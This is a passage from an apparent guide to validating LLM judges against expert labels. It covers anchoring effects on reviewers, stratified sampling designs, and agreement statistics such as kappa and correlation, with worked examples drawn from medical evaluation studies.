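Schroeder and colleagues found that showing reviewers the judge's verdict and asking them to correct it changes the labels, although it would be quicker than having them label unaided. They recruited 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from community conversations, and the main experiment used 200 excerpts from New York discussions about health and vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. One group worked unaided, while the others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 as plain text, as text attributed to AI, or as answers already highlighted.

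Without suggestions, the workers' majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. In the groups that saw the suggestions, one of which knew they came from AI, the majority chose 81% to 87%. As a result, GPT-4's average F1 rose from 0.47 when scored against the unaided labels to 0.79 when scored against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as plain text. Workers who saw suggestions didn't finish faster, but they felt more confident.

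The suggestions also made the workers agree with each other more. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose was 8% without suggestions and 38% when the answers were already highlighted. High agreement between reviewers is therefore weak evidence of quality if they have all seen the same suggestion.

The workers may have accepted some suggestions because they were right. The labels were a matter of interpretation, unaided workers often disagreed, and there was no independent answer to check them against. Schroeder and colleagues also note that experts may resist suggestions better than crowdworkers do. Still, hiding the judge's score has no drawback, and showing it could distort the results substantially. Suppose that experts in the worked example saw the judge's verdict and accepted it on half of the 2,200 outputs where they would otherwise have overruled it. The judge's measured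 J would rise from 0.50 to 0.73, and the share of acceptable outputs would appear to be 65% when it is 60%.

Machine drafts are less of a problem when later reviewers don't know where the text came from. For JHealthBench-L, GPT-5.5 drafted the Japanese criteria and specialists adopted 81% of its proposals, either because the drafts were good or possibly because the specialists were tired. Two other physicians then reviewed every criterion without knowing its source. They asked for changes to 5.0% of the adopted drafts and 6.7% of the criteria that specialists had rewritten, so the specialists don't seem to have accepted drafts too readily. This evidence only covers writing criteria, though, and experts may find a finished verdict harder to ignore than a drafted criterion.

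### More raters or more outputs?

A developer who can afford 1,000 ratings could ask two people to rate 500 outputs, or ten people to rate 100. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), from the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google, studies this choice with a simulator built from real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and tweets about jobs. Each simulated item has its own probabilities of receiving each rating. The simulator draws human ratings and model A's answers from these probabilities, and draws model B's answers from the same probabilities with noise added. Model A is therefore better by design, and a good evaluation should detect this reliably.

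Pandita and colleagues varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500. On every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough with at least one way of scoring the models. These smallest sufficient totals almost always had more than ten raters per item, far above the usual three to five. Korn and Welty explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) that the best split between items and raters depends on what the developer wants to measure. More items generally work better if the score compares majority votes, while more raters per item work better if it compares the full spread of opinion, because a three-to-two vote then counts differently from a five-to-nothing vote.

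Other studies disagree on whether to collect more ratings per item or to rate more items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that up to 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than fewer ratings on more items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for raters who may be strict or lenient across the many items they rate. This raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 on the chatbot safety data, and from 9 to 20 on the toxic comments. But *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating on each document gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents. That study compared only one rating with two, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from ten or more.

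The large numbers come from subjective tasks where raters are easier to recruit than physicians. JHealthBench-L budgeted 15 minutes per reviewer for each case, so 79 cases take two reviewers about 40 hours in total and would take ten reviewers nearly 200. To measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity, a developer needs pass/fail labels, and labeling more outputs usually helps more than adding raters for each output. Two experts per output, with a third for disagreements, seems a reasonable default. A larger panel can rate a small subset to show how widely experts differ.

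### Criteria that change during the review

Experts don't always know their criteria before they start grading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) studied nine practitioners who used a tool for building LLM judges. They needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria, which the paper calls criteria drift. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs a person had seen. For example, a reviewer may not think to forbid invented phone numbers until a chatbot gives one.

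Criteria drift means that an expert's first and last labels can reflect different standards. If the standard becomes stricter, an unchanged judge will seem to have become more lenient. JHealthBench-L had a version of this problem because its physicians reviewed the criteria and graded responses in the same session. The two physicians had read different wordings of 66 criteria, and the later review had to settle those labels.

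Small changes in a rubric's wording can affect many verdicts. Hisada and colleagues had an LLM judge grade the same responses with a machine-translated rubric and with the final Japanese one. Its verdicts changed on 17.7% of the criteria whose wording differed and, because the judge is inconsistent, on 7.3% of those whose wording was identical.

It is better to expect the criteria to change during the training round, freeze them while collecting a calibration sample, and number every later version. Freezing the rubric permanently would leave missing deadlines unpenalized. When a criterion changes, experts should rerate the earlier outputs it affects so that the developer can compare the old results with the new ones.

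### One label or a distribution?

Even careful experts with a good rubric will sometimes disagree. Ye and colleagues give an example in which the answer depends on which official guidance a physician follows. To compare opioid doses, physicians convert them to an equivalent dose of morphine. Older US guidance multiplied methadone doses above 60 mg a day by 12, while the current guidance multiplies them by 4.7, and some states still publish the older figures. For a patient who takes 70 mg a day, a physician using the older guidance would answer 840 mg and one using the current guidance would answer 329 mg, and neither would have made a mistake.

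One response to disagreement between experts is to force a single label. A release decision requires a yes or no, and so does calculating sensitivity and specificity. The rubric can specify the current guidance, so that the label means "correct under that guidance". Forcing a label works well when the disagreement comes from a mistake, a gap in the rubric or a choice of policy.

Majority vote works less well when physicians differ over something like how much detail a worried patient needs. The alternative is to keep the distribution of ratings. Suppose three out of five physicians would accept each of 100 answers. By majority vote, all 100 are acceptable, but one of those physicians chosen at random would accept an answer only 60% of the time. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. A developer worried about dangerous advice might want to hold back any answer that even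 one physician in five would reject, and a majority label can't identify those answers.

A distribution needs more than two ratings to be informative, so it is too expensive for most outputs. But storing the individual ratings costs almost nothing, and the developer can always calculate a majority from them later, which is useful because the individual ratings can't be recovered from a majority.

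Some outputs should have no label. Ye and colleagues left 160 of their 1,047 test items without a new label because the five runs disagreed too much, and these items are probably among the hardest. Leaving such items out of a pass rate can mislead. If experts accept 560 of 1,000 outputs, reject 360 and can't settle 80, dropping the 80 gives a pass rate of 61%. The true rate could be from 56% to 64%, depending on how those 80 would turn out, and the developer should report that range.

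## Which outputs should the experts see?

Having experts review only the outputs that the judge failed could save money, but in the worked example it would hide the judge's most common error. The experts would see none of the 1,600 mistaken passes among the 7,000 outputs that the judge passed. They would find the 600 mistaken failures, and correcting only those would raise the reported share of acceptable outputs from 70% to 76%, further from the true 60%.

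The developer can't infer the mistaken passes from the failed outputs either. Even if the experts read all 3,000 failed outputs, the 7,000 passed outputs could in principle all be acceptable or all unacceptable, so the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 76%. Sensitivity and specificity would also stay unknown, since both depend on how many passed outputs are acceptable. Adding the passes that the judge flags as doubtful would help, but it wouldn't reveal the judge's confident mistakes, so the experts also have to read some outputs that nobody has reason to doubt.

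### Strata and weights

Suppose the developer can get 500 expert labels. In a simple random sample, every output has the same chance of selection. The sample would contain about 350 passed outputs and 150 failed ones, but by chance it might contain 370 and 130. The estimate would then tend to be too high, because passed outputs are more often acceptable.

Stratified sampling removes this source of error. The developer divides the outputs into non-overlapping groups called strata, decides how many labels each stratum will get, and draws outputs at random within each one. Under proportional allocation, a stratum's share of the labels equals its share of the outputs. If the strata are the outputs the judge passed and those it failed, the sample contains exactly 350 passed and 150 failed outputs.

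If experts read everything, they would accept 77.1% of the passed outputs (5,400 of 7,000) and 20% of the failed ones (600 of 3,000). The sample gives an estimate of each rate, and the developer weights each by the stratum's share of all outputs:

0.7 × 0.771 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.60

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth because of which outputs the draw happened to include. For the two designs, it is

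simple random sample: √(0.60 × 0.40 / 500) = 0.0219

stratified sample: √(0.7² × 0.771 × 0.229 / 350 + 0.3² × 0.20 × 0.80 / 150) = 0.0185

These formulas ignore a small gain in precision from sampling without replacement. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so a simple random sample would need (0.0219 / 0.0185)² ≈ 1.4 times as many labels, or about 700, to be as precise as the 500 stratified labels.

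Proportional allocation takes no account of how much the experts' verdicts vary within a stratum. If experts accepted every output in one stratum, a single label would be enough there, although the developer wouldn't know this in advance. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives more labels to strata that are large or have a wide spread of verdicts:

labels for a stratum = total labels × (size × spread) / (sum of size × spread over all strata)

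The spread is the standard deviation of the expert verdicts. For pass/fail labels with acceptance rate p, it is √(p × (1 − p)), which is greatest when experts accept half the outputs. Here it is 0.42 for outputs the judge passed and 0.40 for those it failed. The two values are so close that Neyman allocation moves only five labels.

| Design | Passed outputs | Failed outputs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
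| Simple random | about 350 | about 150 | 0.0219 |
| Proportional | 350 | 150 | 0.0185 |
| Neyman | 355 | 145 | 0.0185 |
| Equal | 250 | 250 | 0.0201 |

Equal allocation is less precise overall, but it gives a better estimate for the failed outputs, which are the smaller group. It also requires weighting the labels. Experts would accept about 193 of the 250 passed outputs and 50 of the 250 failed ones, or 48.6% of the 500 sampled. To correct for the unequal sampling, the developer counts each passed label as 7,000/250 = 28 outputs and each failed label as 3,000/250 = 12. This gives 193 × 28 + 50 × 12 = 6,004 acceptable outputs, or 60%. The weighting is equivalent to dividing each label by the output's probability of selection, which Kim includes in the proposed estimator.

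*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used equal allocation to check LLM judges. For each type of score, the researchers drew 15 outputs from each of nine models, spread evenly across the judge's score levels. The experts saw neither the judge's label nor the model's name. This design gives rare scores as much attention as common ones, but the researchers caution that the agreement figures describe the sample, not the judge's average agreement over the benchmark's raw output.

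### What to stratify by

The judge's score is the natural first choice for stratifying the outputs, because the developer already has it for every output and it usually predicts the expert verdict. If the judge scores from 0 to 100, the developer can use finer strata than pass and fail, such as ten groups of equal size.

Task type matters when the judge is better at some tasks than others. Kim considers two groups of 500 outputs, where the squared correlation between judge and expert ratings is 0.8 in one group and 0.3 in the other. Matching the precision of 200 expert ratings takes 94 ratings if 33 come from the first group and 61 from the second, but 195 with a poor split of 150 and 45. The reduction in expert ratings is much smaller when compared with sampling both groups at the same rate. Kim calculates that it is barely 2% when the judge's quality differs moderately between groups, and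 up to 12.9% when it differs greatly.

Risk is a reason to give some outputs more than their proportional share of labels, even if this makes the overall estimate less precise. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 outputs give drug doses and experts would accept 80% of them. Proportional allocation would assign them 25 labels, for a standard error of eight percentage points, so the developer couldn't tell a rate of 80% from one of 70%. With 100 labels, the standard error would be four points. To calculate the overall rate, the developer would then count each of those labels as five outputs and each of the other 400 as almost 24.

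Outputs unlike those in earlier calibration samples, such as those on a new topic or from a new model version, should have their own stratum because the judge's known error rates may not apply to them. Setting a minimum number of labels for this stratum prevents a random draw from missing it.

Combining all these divisions would produce too many strata. Ten score groups, four task types, two levels of risk and two of novelty make 160 strata, which leaves about three labels for each. Developers can use fewer score groups and merge the small strata that matter least.

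### Adding a correction to the strata

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) adds stratified sampling to prediction-powered inference, which corrects the judge's average score using its errors on a labelled sample. Each stratum has its own correction, and the judge's scores get more weight in strata where they follow the human labels closely. This helps if, for example, the judge is better at confirming correct answers than at refuting wrong ones.

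Fisch and colleagues proved that stratifying never makes the average less precise when samples are large, allocation is proportional, and the judge's scores keep the same weight. In simulations, stratifying helped substantially when the judge's bias or noise differed between strata, and made no difference when the judge was equally good in both.

They also tested the method on real data, usually with ten equal-sized strata based on the judge's scores. One dataset had 2,727 machine-written summaries, which people had labelled as supported or unsupported by the source document. With 300 human labels, the method's estimate was about as precise as one from 600 labels without a judge. This version gave more labels to strata where the judge seemed less confident. If that confidence is wrong, the estimate stays valid for large samples but may be less precise.

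Stratification, correction and unequal allocation all changed at once, so it's unclear which of them produced the twofold saving. If stratification alone provided most of the benefit, a developer could use a procedure that is much simpler to run and explain.

### How much does each part save?

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied which outputs experts should see by changing one part of the procedure at a time. They used datasets in which people had already labelled every item, hid the labels, and revealed only those for the items each procedure selected. They could then compare every estimate with the result from the full set of human labels.

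Three of the datasets record which of two responses people preferred: 648 pairs from AlpacaFarm, 2,870 from Chatbot Arena and 2,017 from HelpSteer3. A Mistral model and a Qwen model judged each pair in both orders, and Liu and colleagues averaged the two scores. The fourth dataset, AttributedQA, contains answers by 19 systems to the same 1,000 questions, with human labels for whether the cited evidence supports each answer. An automatic scorer called AutoAIS had already rated these answers.

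The main tests used labels for a quarter of each dataset. As a baseline, Liu and colleagues divided the outputs into ten strata by score, sampled proportionally from each and took the weighted average of the human labels. In datasets with natural groups, such as task types, each group had its own ten strata. The error measure was mean squared error, the average squared difference between an estimate and the true value.

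Without stratifying by score, the error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data and almost three times as high for one AttributedQA system. The benefit of stratifying disappeared when Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores among the items, so it came from the information in the scores, not from dividing the sample.

Even the best possible fixed linear correction then reduced the error by only a further 1.00% to 5.27%. Finding that correction required all the human labels, which a developer wouldn't have. Fitting a correction to the sampled labels alone gave results ranging from a 2.5% reduction in error to a 0.5% increase for the most stable method in the main comparison.

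The same kind of correction helped far more without score strata, where a linear version cut the error on the preference data by 5.5% to 38.4%. Stratification and correction evidently draw on the same information. Outputs within a narrow score group have similar scores, so a correction has little variation to use. In the worked example, which is the extreme case, the judge gives only a pass or a fail, so every output in a stratum has the same verdict and a correction based on the verdict would change nothing.

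Correction can still help a developer whose labels come from a simple random sample or from a sample with only a few wide strata. But any claimed saving should be measured against a stratified sample that uses the same scores, because a comparison with a simple random sample includes gains that stratification could have produced without correction.

### When unequal allocation backfires

Neyman allocation needs the spread of expert verdicts, which the developer doesn't know before collecting labels. Liu and colleagues estimated this spread from the judge's confidence, much as Fisch and colleagues had done, and compared the result with proportional allocation. The error fell for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems. The change in error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

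The rule's biggest success was on a system where human verdicts didn't vary at all in the five lowest score groups, because it moved labels from those groups to ones where verdicts did vary. Its biggest failure was on a system where the scores in the top group were almost 1. Scores that high implied that people would accept nearly every answer, so the rule cut the group's labels from 25 to five, but people accepted only 77% of the group's answers.

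A developer could make the same mistake with the judge in the worked example. Experts accept 77.1% of its passes, but suppose the developer believes the figure is 99%. Neyman's formula would then assign 184 labels to passed outputs and 316 to failed ones. The weighted estimate would still be right on average, but its standard error would be 0.0227, larger than the 0.0219 from a simple random sample.

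Liu and colleagues also found that making the judges artificially more confident increased the error in 26 of 27 tests, while making them less confident reduced it in 20. Overconfidence is dangerous here because it makes experts less likely to see the judge's mistakes.

Unequal allocation can also make comparisons between models less reliable. With 250 labels for each AttributedQA system, the confidence-based rule gave more accurate scores than proportional allocation for most systems, but it identified the best system less often (in 97.2% of trials, compared with 99.1%). With 100 labels per system, it picked the wrong system as best in 14.2% of trials, compared with 10.1% for proportional allocation. A ranking depends on the errors in the differences between systems' scores, and these errors can grow even when most individual scores become more accurate.

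### Learning the allocation from a pilot

A developer can spend part of the budget on a pilot sample, measure the spread in each stratum and allocate the remaining labels accordingly. Liu and colleagues used at least a fifth of the labels for the pilot. When they averaged all the labels in each stratum, the pilot-based allocation gave larger errors than the confidence-based one for all 19 AttributedQA systems.

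An allocation halfway between the two had a lower error than the confidence-based rule for 17 of the 19 systems, with a median reduction of 7.4%. On the preference data, however, it helped in only one of eight tests.

The compromise also made the uncertainty look too small. The ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 88.09% to 93.54% of repeated samples, depending on the system. For confidence-based allocation without learning, the figure was close to 95%, ranging from 93.75% to 95.08%.

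The problem arises because the pilot labels affect how many more labels their stratum receives. Suppose the experts happen to accept every output in a small pilot from one stratum. The verdicts there seem to vary little, so the developer collects few further labels, and the pilot dominates the stratum's average. If the pilot had produced mixed verdicts, the developer would have collected more labels, and the pilot would have counted for less in the average.

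Coverage was even lower for the original learned allocation, at 75.24% to 91.22%. Liu and colleagues recalculated these intervals with a reliable estimate of their width, which raised coverage to between 86.76% and 95.06%. Removing the bias as well brought it to about 95% for every system. A developer couldn't make either correction during a real evaluation, because both require the complete set of human labels.

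When there are no relevant earlier labels, Liu and colleagues recommend dividing the outputs into five to ten strata by score, sampling from each in proportion to its size, and taking a weighted average of the human labels. That seems the right default, although their judges and datasets can't represent every task. The number of strata should also depend on how many labels the budget allows. With 100 labels on HelpSteer3, using ten score groups for each of the four task types left 30 of the 40 strata with only two labels each. Using five score groups gave a lower error.

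### Active sampling

Active sampling chooses individual outputs instead of setting quotas for strata. An output is more likely to go to the experts if the judge's confidence in its rating seems low, and the final estimate weights each label to compensate for the uneven selection. Liu and colleagues tested two such methods with a nominal 250 labels per AttributedQA system. One of them, RobustASI, also uses a pilot to guard against misleading confidence.

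For 18 of the 19 systems, RobustASI had a lower error than a version of itself that selected outputs uniformly, but it outperformed the simple stratified baseline for only four. The other method outperformed the baseline for seven. RobustASI also controls only the expected number of labels, and it exceeded the nominal budget in about 48% of runs. This may be difficult for a developer who has booked a fixed number of physician hours.

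### Sampling to measure the judge's agreement

The designs described so far estimate how many outputs are acceptable. A developer may instead want to know how closely the judge agrees with people, and the best sample for measuring that can be different.

*Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues) studied judges that rate how relevant a document is to a search query. It tested three open models on three collections of human-rated search results. The procedure added human labels one at a time until the estimated agreement had a margin of error of 0.05.

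In every test, the judge's own relevance label was the best single predictor of whether the judge was right. It did far better than the probability the model assigned to that label. The models made mistakes mainly on certain labels, and their confidence was a poor guide to which labels those were.

Merlo and colleagues measured the average size of the judge's errors and found that stratifying by the judge's label needed 12% to 76% fewer human labels than simple random sampling. Adding the label's probability produced the largest reduction, from about 824 human labels to 115 for one model on one collection. But they repeated each test only ten times, too few to establish whether the 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. This needs checking because a procedure that stops when its estimated uncertainty is low can stop too early by chance.

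The savings also depended on the measure. For Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, stratification saved up to 20% of the labels on two collections but needed more than random sampling on the third, in the worst case 3,025 labels instead of 1,298. The judges had marked over 85% of that collection's documents irrelevant, and the formula for kappa required a substantial number of labels from every stratum, including the small ones.

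*Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (Unell, Dullerud et al., NeurIPS 2025) compared random selection with seven other ways of choosing outputs. It measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, which shows how closely two sets of scores match. The best result was a 41% relative improvement in the precision of the estimated correlation. The paper's poster reports that selecting from clusters of similar outputs can help when labels are scarce. The paper also derives a limit on the number of labels needed, assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution.

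*Metric Match*, a follow-up by Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), uses other language models to choose the sample. The judge and the other models score every output, and the developer calculates how closely the judge agrees with the others over the whole set. A program then draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one in which this agreement is closest to the overall figure. The experts label only that subset.

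Across 75 combinations of judge, dataset and quality, the method reduced the average estimation error by 18.7% and needed 32.5% fewer human labels than random selection. But it gave the better estimate in only 53.8% of individual trials, so a developer using it once could easily do worse than with a random draw. It gives up the guarantee of an unbiased estimate in exchange for a smaller average error. It also assumes that a subset that represents the models' agreement well will represent human agreement well too, which may not hold if the models share a blind spot. The stratified sample in the comparison drew equal numbers from each score group and didn't use weights, so the result doesn't show that the method is better than proportional stratification.

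### Estimating a rate or finding new failures

A random sample is good for estimating how often the judge is wrong, but it is a slow way to discover rare failures. If one output in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, a random sample of 500 outputs will contain no examples of it about 61% of the time. Experts looking for such errors should read suspicious outputs, such as those that users complain about or that two judges disagree on.

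Suppose the developer in the worked example suspects that the judge passes too many long answers without sources. The judge passed 700 such answers, and experts would reject 60% of them. If the experts read 100 of these chosen at random, they would find about 60 mistaken passes, compared with about 23 if they read 100 chosen at random from all passed outputs.

Adding those 100 labels to the 350 already collected from passed outputs would distort the estimates. The original labels include 80 rejections, so the combined set would have 140 rejections out of 450. The acceptance rate for passed outputs would appear to be 68.9% instead of 77.1%, and the overall estimate would drop to 54.2%. The developer might conclude that quality had fallen by almost six points, even though neither the model nor the judge had changed.

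Weights can fix this, because the developer knows the size of the suspicious group and drew from it at random. The developer treats the group as its own stratum. About 35 of the original 350 labels also belong to it, bringing its total to 135. Of these, 81 are rejections, or 60%, which gives an estimated 420 unacceptable outputs among the group's 700. The other 315 labels include 59 rejections and represent 6,300 outputs, of which about 1,180 are unacceptable. The total is 1,600, the correct number of mistaken passes.

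Weights can't fix a sample that experts chose by hand or collected from complaints, because nobody knows each output's chance of being included. They also can't account for outputs that had no chance of selection. The developer should keep the labels from hand-picked and complaint-based samples in a separate file and leave them out of every rate. If a random sample isn't possible, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises disclosing this with the result.

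The separate file is still useful for improving the judge. The same guide recommends tuning a judge on data that doesn't overlap with the human-labelled sample used for the statistics, and newly discovered failures are ideal for this. Kim similarly distinguishes estimation from active learning, in which people label the examples with the most uncertain predictions so that the model can learn from them. Those labels are meant to improve future predictions and needn't represent the outputs as a whole.

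Once the search finds a new kind of failure, the random sample can show whether it is common. A developer with 500 labels could use 100 for searching and 400 for estimation. The standard error would rise from 0.0185 to 0.0207, still slightly below that of a simple random sample of 500.

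## How is disagreement between judge and experts measured?

Once experts have labelled a sample, the developer can compare their verdict on each output with the judge's. The right statistic depends on what the judge is for, because a judge can do well for one purpose and badly for another. A team that blocks unsafe answers needs the judge to be right about each one. A team that reports a pass rate needs the average to be right, and a team choosing between models needs the ranking to be right. Anyone trying to improve the judge also has to know which criteria or kinds of output it gets wrong.

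### Agreement on single outputs

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which the judge and the experts give the same verdict. When the experts' verdicts count as correct, raw agreement is the judge's accuracy, which is 0.78 in the worked example.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance. The judge passes 70% of outputs and the experts pass 60%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% of outputs and both would fail 0.30 × 0.40 = 12%, for a chance agreement of 0.54. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judge covers:

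kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.78 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. With 500 labels from a simple random sample, the 95% interval around a kappa of 0.52 would run from about 0.44 to 0.60.

Kappa also depends on how many of the outputs are acceptable. In every row of this table, the judge has the same sensitivity (0.90), specificity (0.60) and J (0.50):

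| Acceptable outputs | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.630 | 0.540 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.690 | 0.480 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.780 | 0.540 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 0.870 | 0.780 | 0.41 |
| 95% | 0.885 | 0.838 | 0.29 |

If the model improves until 95% of its outputs are acceptable, raw agreement rises and kappa falls by almost half, even though the judge is as accurate as before on both good and bad outputs. Researchers often label ranges of kappa "moderate" or "substantial", but those labels mean little without the acceptance rate. If developers also report sensitivity and specificity, readers can see whether the judge or the mix of outputs differs between two studies.

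The sampling design also affects kappa. If experts label 250 passed and 250 failed outputs from the worked example and the developer forgets to weight them, kappa is 0.57 instead of 0.52.

### Scores on a scale

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad, which makes little sense on a five-point scale. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with its size:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

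With quadratic weights, the penalty is the squared difference between the scores, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form, one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Its expected disagreement is calculated from all the ratings pooled, whereas kappa uses each rater's own distribution of scores. Alpha also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings, which is useful when each physician has read only some of the outputs. In the worked example, alpha is also 0.52.

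Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same with their ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that the two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A version called tau-b adjusts for ties.

These statistics can give very different results for the same scores. Suppose experts give equal numbers of 1s, 2s, 3s and 4s, and the judge always scores one point higher.

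| Statistic | Result |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 0.67 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.71 |
| Any of the three correlations | 1.00 |

*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* relays the advice to report expert agreement as a Spearman or Kendall correlation. Either would make this judge look perfect, even though, with a pass mark of 4, the judge would pass half of the outputs and the experts only a quarter.

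### Is the average right?

The mean signed difference is the average of the judge's score minus the expert's score. A positive value means the judge is lenient. In the worked example, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, it is (1,600 − 600) / 10,000 = +0.10, the ten-point gap. The mean absolute difference, which ignores the direction of each error, is 0.22.

Some studies report the median difference, which can hide a bias. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* reports an intraclass correlation of 0.818 between its best judge and human evaluators, with a median score difference of 0. The judge in the worked example also has a median difference of 0 because it matches the experts on most outputs, but its average is ten points too high.

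In a study in Rwanda, *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, published in npj Digital Medicine, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) compared the average scores of five LLM judges with scores from six local clinicians. Both groups rated answers that five language models and other clinicians had written to questions from community health workers. The study reports 524 question-answer pairs but about 3,000 rated responses, apparently because each question had up to six answers. The clinicians scored responses from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as likelihood of harm and understanding of the local context, and discussed any scores more than one point apart.

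Williams and colleagues counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its average score was within 0.2 points of theirs. The best judge, Claude 4.1 Opus, met this test on four of the 11 criteria. MedGemma met it on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. Gemini was too lenient on eight criteria and GPT-5 too harsh on eight. These models date from 2025 and were given one simple prompt, so newer or better-instructed judges may do better.

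Even the four matches are only between average scores. A judge that gave every response the clinicians' average score would match on all 11 criteria without distinguishing good responses from bad ones. Agreement on single responses was low, with an average weighted kappa of 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, compared with 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two judges. The judges evidently applied similar standards that the clinicians didn't share, so agreement among LLM judges is poor evidence that any of them agrees with experts.

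Krippendorff's alpha reversed the order of the two groups, with the clinicians more consistent (0.55) than the judges (0.50). Williams and colleagues attribute this largely to outlying judges, since removing Gemini raised the judges' alpha by 0.04.

Combining judges helped only a little. A simple average of all five judges matched the clinicians on only one criterion. A weighted average of three judges matched them on five, but Williams and colleagues chose the weights to fit the same clinicians' scores, so the gain might not carry over to new responses.

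*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports a better result. Its judge agreed closely with physicians on answers to patients' questions about medical procedures, and gave a similar estimate of the system's overall performance. The study still recommends using the judge to screen answers and flag uncertain or risky ones for human review, not to replace physicians.

### Does the judge rank systems correctly?

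A judge can be badly wrong about the average and still rank models correctly. In the worked example, the better model still comes first, with 75% against 70%. The same holds for any judge with a J above zero, as long as its error rates are the same for every model.

In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a much stricter judge. Their benchmark has 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes/no criteria. For 250 of the cases, two separate groups of physicians checked the answers of 11 models, so each group made 82,500 decisions. The groups marked 51.0% and 54.3% of the criteria as met. A GPT-5.1 judge marked only 36.9% as met, at least 14 percentage points below either group.

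To check the ranking, Zheng and colleagues compared the strict judge with a small Qwen model that they had trained on physicians' labels. Both judges ranked GPT-5.2 first, and their top fives had four models in common. Across all 11 models, the Spearman correlation was 0.79 and Kendall's tau-b was 0.64. If there were no ties, the judges ordered 45 of the 55 possible pairs of models the same way. This agreement is good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to choose between close competitors. It is also only indirect evidence that physicians would agree with the strict judge's ranking, because both judges were automated.

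The order becomes unreliable when the judge's error rates differ between models. Response length is one likely cause. In the Rwanda study, each standard deviation of extra length multiplied the odds of a higher score by 1.20 for the clinicians, 2.57 for Claude and 3.38 for Gemini. Some of the longer responses may have been better, but Gemini's scores rose far more with length than the clinicians' did. Suppose the weaker model in the worked example writes longer answers, and the judge passes 55% of its unacceptable outputs instead of 40%. The weaker model's pass rate would be 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.40 = 76%, one percentage point above the better model's.

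A judge can agree well with experts across all outputs and still have different error rates for different models, so developers should estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for each model they want to compare.

### Where do the errors fall?

An overall statistic can also hide a serious weakness in a small stratum. Suppose the judge in the worked example passes 70 of the 100 unacceptable answers about drug doses. Its false-positive rate on drug doses is 0.70, but its overall rate is still 0.40 because these 70 are a small part of its 1,600 mistaken passes.

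Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI CONSILIUM* that developers should validate a medical judge separately on each criterion, because agreement about factual completeness may not extend to treatment or safety. For each criterion, they chose the wording of their judge's instructions by the mean absolute difference between the judge's scores and physicians' scores on a scale from 0 to 3. They treat that number as a summary of error, not as complete proof of validity, because it assumes that the distances between scores are meaningful. A move from 0 ("not met") to 1 counts the same as a move from 2 ("mostly adequate") to 3, though the first may matter much more to a patient.

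In the Rwanda study, checking each criterion separately showed that virtually all the judges gave every response a perfect score on the potential for demographic bias, while the clinicians saw problems in some. A judge that always gives the same score has a kappa of 0 on that criterion, however high its raw agreement. The gap between the judges' average scores and the clinicians' was also larger in Kinyarwanda than in English, by 0.24 points for MedGemma, 0.12 for GPT-5 and 0.05 for Claude.

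Statistics can show where a judge and experts disagree, but explaining why requires reading the outputs. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, after turning multiple-choice exam questions into open-ended ones. A DeepSeek judge decided whether answers from four models matched the official answers, and medical experts made the same yes/no decision. Kappa between the judge and the experts was 0.649 on 743 valid expert labels. The judge seems to have passed 270 answers and the experts 220. If so, the kappa implies about 116 disagreements, and in about 83 of them the judge passed an answer that the expert failed.

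A senior physician reviewed 74 disagreements and found six patterns:

- **Errors in extra material.** The answer included something unnecessary, and the addition contained a mistake.
- **Another reading of the question.** The answer addressed a reasonable interpretation that the official answer didn't cover.
- **Too little detail.** The answer was on the right subject but less specific than the official one.
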